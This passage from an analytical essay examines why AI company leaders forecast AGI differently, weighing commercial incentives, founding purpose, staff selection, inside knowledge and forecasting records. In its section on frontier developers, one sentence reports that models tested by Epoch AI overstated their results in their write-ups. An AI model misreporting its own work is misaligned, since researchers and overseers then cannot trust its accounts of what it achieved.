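| June–July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | AI is not humanity's last invention |
| November 2026 | Companies should limit how far superintelligence exceeds people | "AGI-pilled" about the economy |

The February 2026 exchange between Altman and Nadella fits the incentives best. Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI "or very close to it", and Nadella disagreed in the same article, according to *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship*. Both men knew the same models well, and each took the position that suited his own company.

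But Altman withdrew his claim about AGI within days, which would be odd if he were trying to escape a contract. TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying he meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He added that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. The claim had little contractual value anyway, because by then an expert panel had to verify any declaration. Later that month he said in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026).

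After April, Altman no longer had a contractual reason to exaggerate, but in July he made a bigger claim than before. The contract clause therefore cannot explain the July claim, though a broader commercial motive could, because OpenAI still needed investors.

Nadella moved in the predicted direction, but late. In June he told the New York Times podcast Hard Fork that AI had made great progress in coding but would not be humanity's last invention. He also repeated his old test, that AI would have failed if the economy still grew by only 2%, according to 凤凰网's *微软CEO纳德拉：AGI并非终点，无脑烧钱撑不起AI未来* (2026). He did not call himself "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming, until November, more than six months after the clause lost its effect. Even then he meant only that AGI could transform the economy and politics, and he gave no date.

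If Nadella had been lying to protect Microsoft's contract, he could have stopped in May. The delay could mean that he had believed what suited Microsoft and gradually stopped believing it, or that he honestly changed his mind after the results of the summer and autumn.

Nadella's remarks in November suggest a different commercial interest. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which quotes The Verge at length, reports that he had been answering questions about Anthropic's new office products. These compete directly with Microsoft's. He warned of an economy in which a single model learns every trade and takes over one industry after another, and told the reporter, "You are also going to somehow be some affiliate of Anthropic." A seller of office software has more reason than most people to fear that outcome. His business may therefore influence which danger he talks about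 more than it influences whether he believes in AGI.

Microsoft's interests were also more mixed than the test assumes. According to Microsoft, in October 2025 it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft therefore gained as a shareholder and supplier whenever investors thought OpenAI was close to AGI. In 2019, when the clause was strictest, Microsoft joined OpenAI in talking publicly about building AGI. The clause may explain part of the disagreement in February 2026, but it explains very little of how the two men's statements changed over time.

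### How promises attract money

A promise about a future technology can serve the person who makes it and still come true, partly because other people believed it. The promise attracts investment, skilled people and public legitimacy, which make the technology more likely to arrive. Sociologists such as Mads Borup and Harro van Lente have studied this process in what they call the sociology of expectations.

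Microsoft, for example, put its first $1 billion into OpenAI even though Bill Gates reportedly told Satya Nadella that the money would probably be burned, as TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025) recounts. The deal gave OpenAI the computing power to train GPT-3, which made the company's next promise easier to believe. A promise may also force competitors to announce a similar goal to keep their researchers, as Meta did in 2024. Forecasts of short timelines could therefore have spread through the industry without anyone lying.

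A promise can attract the money to test a technology fairly, but money alone does not ensure that the technology will work. According to the AI Now Institute, the American government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s on the Strategic Computing Initiative. The program aimed for broad advances in AI, much as companies do now, but did not meet its own goals.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is more critical of such promises, which it calls "deep hype". Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague later date, so nobody can check it now and investors are never disappointed. The paper lists nine uncertainties that keep the promise of AGI open. Four concern the technology: what it is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money. The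 other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

Altman has provided some support for this idea. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* quotes him proposing that people agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and turn to superintelligence. As the old goal came within reach, he suggested a more distant one, though it was also more specific. He suggested that AI would count as superintelligent when it could do a better job than any person, even one with AI to help, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory.

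Belsunces Gonçalves also claims that changes in forecast dates often reflect funding cycles, but the paper does not compare the dates of forecasts with those of funding rounds, which could test the claim. One of its own examples, Legg's forecast, counts against it. His even odds for 2028 stayed the same from 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, to 2025, long after Google had bought it. Altman's record is mixed. In January 2025 he first raised expectations and then told people to cut them, although OpenAI was three months away from raising up to $40 billion.

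The paper has two other weaknesses. It is a theoretical study of selected statements and gives no rule for choosing them, so a different selection might have led to a different conclusion. It also states that AGI is "not technically feasible", after acknowledging that researchers disagree about this. If AGI is impossible, every promise to build it is hype, so much of the paper's argument depends on this assumption when it should depend on evidence.

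### Two essays compared

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks at the wording of such promises more closely, by comparing Altman's "The Intelligence Age" with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both:

1. Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous promises. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets before he predicts cures for most diseases.
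2. Each presents AGI as the next step in history, not as something that particular companies chose to build. Altman's sequence runs from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age, and he sums up decades of disputed research in the words "deep learning worked".
3. Each admits that there are risks, but the admission hardly affects his conclusions.
4. Each makes his own company seem necessary to the future he describes, without mentioning competitors, investors or revenue.

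Barkett concludes that the two companies' essays are similar at least partly because the companies are in the same position, even though they compete and their leaders have different styles and views on risk. Both are building a technology with huge claimed effects, under few rules and a lot of scrutiny, and both need people to accept that they should be the ones to build it.

A simpler reading is that both essays are rational signals, in which talk of inevitability supports the company's valuation and talk of curing disease keeps regulators friendly. Barkett accepts this but thinks it incomplete, because such an essay also helps create the authority it relies on by presenting its author as someone entitled to say what the future will be. The difference matters for policy because the government could deal with mere sales pitches by making companies disclose their interests, but disclosure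 would do little about the belief that AI companies are the natural people to decide.

Barkett only interprets two essays, and has no data on whether readers found them persuasive. Barkett also doesn't compare them with an essay from a company that isn't building AGI, so we can't tell whether the four moves are specific to AGI companies or common in optimistic essays generally. The head of a biotechnology company writing about ending cancer might well use all four.

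It is also hard to see what Amodei could have written to avoid the third move. Barkett does offer a test for the first move, which is whether a qualification narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei's list of bottlenecks partly passes, because it led him to doubt that a century of progress could fit into one year. But he was also open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, which averages at least a century per year, so the list did not narrow his claims very much.

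### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics often say that companies' warnings about AI, like their promises, serve commercial interests. Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Pumps the Breaks on AI Hype* reports their charge that Altman stirs up fear to gain power through regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The charge is plausible, because a rule that costs every company $50 million a year would hardly affect OpenAI but could ruin a small competitor. Huang has also accused AI leaders of hidden motives.

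If fear sold AI, however, the heads of the largest technology companies would have good reason to spread it. Most of them have done the opposite:

- In 2016 an interviewer asked Zuckerberg whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was "overhyped".
- Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".
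- Huang told The New Yorker that November that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

At the end of 2024, Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who had said outright that AI could threaten human survival. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to talk him out of such warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Zuckerberg evidently thought the warnings were bad for business.

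Altman's record does not fit well with the version of the marketing theory in which warnings help only companies that need to impress investors and recruits. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI was announced, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when OpenAI needed far more money, he said he didn't think people would go extinct. His essay "The Intelligence Age", published the following September, does not mention extinction. He became more alarmed again in 2026. If he had been using warnings to raise money, he should have issued more of them as his need for money grew.

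Early statements are good evidence against lying because a future business could not yet have rewarded them, but the evidence is imperfect. Altman was already an investor in start-ups when he wrote that post, and three months later he proposed an AI project to Musk, who shared his fears. Legg gave his 2011 forecast when DeepMind already had investors to impress, though his interest in the subject predated the company. An early belief can also last longer if it turns out to be profitable. Someone who sincerely expected AGI at first might have dropped the idea after a few disappointing years if nobody had been willing to pay for it.

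Companies' responses to regulation reveal more than their warnings do. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of the largest models. OpenAI had been warning about AI for years, so in this case its conduct fits the commercial explanation better than its words do. Supporting regulation in general places very little burden on a company, far less than accepting a particular law.

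The proposals of autumn 2026 are harder to dismiss because they are more specific. The law Amodei proposed would let the government block Anthropic's models, and a company that only wanted publicity would not need to suggest that. But a limit on everyone's progress would also protect whichever company is ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. A company's support for a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be much stronger evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's delay of its next model came closest to such evidence, but investors welcomed the delay, so it doesn't show how much money the company would give up for safety.

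## Do founding purpose, staff and inside knowledge explain the differences?

Commercial incentives fit the views of nine of the twelve companies, but they do not explain why anyone would start a company to build AGI years before it had customers. The founders' purpose may have influenced such companies more than their present business has. Two other possible explanations are that people who expect AGI gather in certain companies, and that the leaders of frontier developers know something outsiders do not.

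### Organisational imprinting

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that organisations often keep features that date from their founding. Founders build with the technology, labour and ideas available to them. The resulting features can last for decades because they still work well, because people depend on them, or because no competitor forces a change. Later researchers named this effect organisational imprinting. In a 2013 review, Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik specified that an imprint forms during a short, sensitive period and persists even when circumstances change a great deal, which distinguishes it from a company's ordinary adaptation to its surroundings.

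James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton tested the idea on young technology companies in Silicon Valley in the 1990s by asking how each founder had originally meant to organise and manage employees. The original plan helped predict how many managers a company had later, and companies that changed their plan lost more staff. These results concern management, so applying them to AI forecasts is an extrapolation. But founders who set out to build AGI write that goal into charters and hire people who share it, which could affect the company's outlook long after its business has changed.

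### The twelve companies again

If imprinting explains the differences, leaders of companies that were founded to build AGI, or that bought a laboratory founded to build it, should forecast short timelines. Leaders of other companies should be doubtful or give no forecast. The table uses the same grades as the test of incentives.

| Company | Original purpose | Prediction | Grade | Purpose correct? | Incentives correct? |
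| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits everyone | Short | Under way | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Safe development of very capable AI | Short | Within about five years | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | AGI that helps people understand the universe | Short | Under way | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Web search, but it bought DeepMind | Short | Within about five years | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Graphics chips | Doubtful | Under way | No | Yes |
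| Alibaba | Online trade | Doubtful | Under way | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Online bookshop | Doubtful | Doubtful or no forecast | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Software for small computers | Doubtful | Doubtful or no forecast | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Office machines | Doubtful | Doubtful or no forecast | Yes | Yes |
| Apple | Personal computers | Doubtful | Doubtful or no forecast | Yes | Yes |
| Stripe | Online payments | Doubtful | Under way | No | No |
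| Meta | Social network for students | Doubtful | Within about five years | No | No |

Founding purpose correctly predicts the forecasts of eight of the twelve companies, one fewer than incentives. Guessing "short" for every company would also get eight right. If the eight short forecasts were distributed among the companies at random, founding purpose would get at least eight right about 14% of the time. The two explanations give different predictions only for Nvidia, Alibaba and Amazon, so only these three help to choose between them. Incentives give the correct prediction for Nvidia and Alibaba, and founding purpose does for Amazon.

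If Nvidia and Alibaba were graded more strictly, as doubtful, founding purpose would get ten predictions right and incentives seven. Random forecasts would match ten or more predictions only about 3% of the time. So incentives better predict who says that AGI has arrived, but founding purpose better predicts companies' forecasts when saying so isn't enough to count as a short forecast.

Identifying a company's original purpose also takes some judgement. The purpose given in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is to build "advanced AI" responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit, and it does not mention AGI. Amazon never bought an AGI laboratory, but in 2024 it hired several founders of Adept, a start-up that aimed to build general intelligence. One of them, David Luan, later ran Amazon's agent laboratory. If hiring them counts as buying an AGI laboratory, the prediction for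 Amazon is wrong.

Google fits the imprinting explanation only because of DeepMind. Page already thought of AI as the ultimate search engine in 2000, so his beliefs may have led Google to buy DeepMind, in which case the purchase does not explain them. Judging Google by Hassabis's views also makes the explanation almost certain to predict correctly, because someone who founded a laboratory to build AGI very probably expects AGI. Imprinting is more useful for explaining why Legg's forecast stayed the same through eleven years inside an advertising company.

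Meta's change of goal is evidence against imprinting, but the laboratory LeCun founded there fits the theory well. LeCun kept his doubts about language models after the company's goal changed, and Zuckerberg seems to have found it easier to put someone else in charge than to change the laboratory's outlook.

Stripe's purpose and products wouldn't lead anyone to expect talk of a singularity, but its founders' acquaintances might. Greg Brockman was Stripe's chief technology officer before he co-founded OpenAI, and Altman was an early investor in Stripe. In 2019, Patrick Collison, one of Stripe's two founders, also called for a new academic field to study how progress happens. None of this proves where the founders got their view, but it shows that a founder's friends and interests can extend well beyond the company's purpose.

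No AI company has yet shown whether its purpose can outlast its founders, which is the hardest test of imprinting. At least one founder still holds a senior post at each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their companies' purposes may have lasted simply because these people expected AGI when they started and still do. Growth can also dilute a purpose while the founders are present. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that grew out of the fear that AI could end humanity and is now worth $1 trillion. Its staff include "true believers", effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) and people who hoped to profit from the share sale, and it is losing allies who helped to build it.

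### Who joins, and what they learn there

A company's purpose affects who applies to work there. If people who expect AGI join the companies that pursue it and doubters work elsewhere, this selection effect will make the companies differ even if nobody changes their mind on the job.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Anthropic's economists (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A detailed Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, explains how the two surveys worked.

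| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates in August 2026 | 11–23 | 9–12 |
| Respondents | 10,980 | 1,334, from all departments |
| Method | Online panel that people choose to join | Internal company poll |
| Weighting | To match the adult population | None |
| "Don't know" | 12–21% chose it, depending on the question | Not an option, but staff could skip questions |
| Expect AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
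| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28%, among those with jobs | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26%, among those who use AI at work | 59% |

Half of the US adults answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030, so the 39% comes from only about half the sample. It also leaves out people who answered "don't know". Counting them as not expecting a discovery would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. The differences in method are therefore much too small to explain the gap.

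Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into the economic model behind Clark's $44 trillion forecast. The median US adult's answers imply that the economy will grow by 5.4% in 2030, matching the model's "substantial" scenario. The median employee's answers imply 17.1% growth, which is faster than the "extreme" scenario and would double the economy in under four and a half years. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves account for the largest part of the gap. The respondents did not forecast these growth rates themselves, and Anthropic stresses that its employees' answers are not company forecasts.

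The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups have the same view of how the labour market works but different experience of AI. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) makes the same point.

That may be right, but the survey cannot show it. If 90% of Anthropic's recruits already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they applied, working there would have changed hardly anyone's mind. If only 39% did, the same share as the public, working there would have changed the minds of more than half of the staff. The survey would report 91% in both cases. Some doubters may also have left, and many of those who stayed own shares. Even the agreement about present AI fits both explanations, because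 people can choose an employer based on what they expect AI to do next.

Employees see a lot that could change their minds. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Zhou adds that the agents spend 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply. If the six hours include that waiting, the agents are active for about 1.2 hours per employee hour. For non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produce would take half the working week. Staff therefore see every day how much AI can do and how much it depends on people.

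Following the same employees over time would help to separate selection from learning. Wilmers and colleagues did this and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Anthropic could do the same for beliefs by asking people for forecasts when they accept a job and every six months afterwards. It would also need a comparison group, since everyone's expectations may rise as AI improves. In the general survey, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% in August to 44% in late September, after OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

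People who turned down an offer from Anthropic would be a good comparison group for those who joined. Suppose 80% of both groups expect such a discovery at first, and a year later the figure is 91% among those who joined and 88% among those who didn't. Working at Anthropic would then have added about three points, and selection would explain most of the gap with the public. An experiment would be better still. The company could give a random half of its non-technical staff early access to a new model and compare the two halves' forecasts a month later.

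Even then, the study would explain only Anthropic's views. To find out whether staff account for the differences between companies, someone would have to ask the same questions at others, such as Apple and IBM.

### What frontier developers can see

Frontier developers use their models before the public does, and they can measure how much those models speed up their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Some researchers used $23,000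 worth of AI in a day, and OpenAI said people were still central to the work.

A doubled success rate matters more for longer projects. If a project consists of five such tasks and nobody corrects a failure, the chance of completing it rises from 0.06% to 2%, or 32 times. That is still very low, which is one reason people remain central. The trend may be misleading because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate would rise even with the same model if they learned which tasks suit agents, and it would understate the real improvement if they handed over harder tasks as agents got better.

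People at OpenAI seem to take the speed-up seriously. When the company published an earlier account of its progress in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of faster progress. He called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something OpenAI's figures do not cover, which is whether AI can invent a new training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the design:

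1. They chose a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.
2. They gave the problem to frontier models that had never seen the paper, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments.
3. They compared the improvement from the models' best method with the improvement from the human one.

Among models that didn't already know about the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models that did know about the method did better. These results cover a single invention, so they can't show how often AI would succeed with others.

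A July study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, suggests the same. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. A follow-up post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, attributes this to a lack of creativity and judgement, and adds that a shortage of computing power may hold research back even if agents overcome these weaknesses.

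These tests do not contradict OpenAI, because an agent that can finish a task that takes an afternoon is useful to a researcher even if it cannot decide what is worth investigating. But someone at OpenAI who sees the success rate double in seven months might well expect agents to become able to do the rest of research too, while someone who reads only Epoch AI's results might not.

This explanation fits the leaders' disagreements badly. Nadella and Altman disagreed in February 2026 about how close AGI was, even though Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models. Hassabis has as much inside knowledge as any chief executive, yet he gives a later date than Amodei. LeCun worked at Meta for twelve years without accepting that language models could learn enough about the physical world. Stripe announced a singularity although it trains no frontier models.

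Much of the evidence is also public. In the May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Import AI, Clark based his argument that AI was automating AI research mainly on public test results, though he also mentioned that most people he met at frontier laboratories now wrote code entirely through AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR tested public models and reached a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They also found that the models' AI research abilities were getting harder to measure, which may give the companies' private data more weight in future.

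### The forecasting record

If company leaders know something useful, their forecasts should be more accurate than other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. He concludes that the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen months.

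| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
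| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) surveyed 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

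Todd's scoring favours optimists in one respect. AI progress sped up during the period, so someone who always predicts rapid advances would have scored well even if they knew nothing about AI. The same person would have scored badly in the years after 2017, when Sutskever told Musk that AI would solve robotics within three years. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

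He judges company leaders as a group only briefly, so it helps to check individual predictions that have come due. AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists several of the misses.

| Who | Prediction | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
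| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the scorecard |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI probably produces new insights | 2026 | Correct |
| Altman, October 2025 | An AI research assistant at the level of an intern | September 2026 | Achieved, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI makes "very small discoveries", with more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 | Too cautious |

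By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions and marked four of them as missed, but yes-or-no grading doesn't show how close some of them were. Under Todd's rule, Amodei's three to six months become as much as eighteen, a period that ends in September 2026. By that autumn, according to Zhou, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted. Amodei was therefore not far off about his own company, though his prediction was about code in general. Musk was much further off. Almost a year after his deadline, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

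OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) based its cautious forecast on what the company's research progress appeared to show. Six months later, one of OpenAI's models disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. People with full access to the most advanced models had therefore underestimated how soon those models would make important discoveries in mathematics. The executives' wrong forecasts, by contrast, were mostly about how quickly AI would take over ordinary work, which also depends on customers and on tasks that are harder to check than a proof.

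Some outsiders forecast about as well as the company leaders. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence within three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI but left in 2024. Although the scenario was too fast overall, it underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion annualised for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

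Todd also made his forecasts more accurate without inside information. By the end of 2025, he had corrected two mistakes. He had assumed the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade, and he had misread how test scores rise. When AI is improving steadily, a low score tends to double in each period, so a move from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Sceptical executives' forecasts are harder to check, because they rarely include dates. No event so far can show whether Krishna's estimate of at most 1% was right. Sceptics outside the companies have made mistakes that are easier to identify. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

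Clark has made several predictions that people can soon check. Ainauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* reports that in May 2026 he predicted AI would work with people on a Nobel Prize-winning discovery within a year. He expected companies run entirely by AI to earn millions of dollars within eighteen months, two-legged robots to help tradespeople within two years, and AI to be able to design its own successors by the end of 2028. Todd's rule allows up to three times as long, which would put the last of these between the end of 2028 and early 2034.
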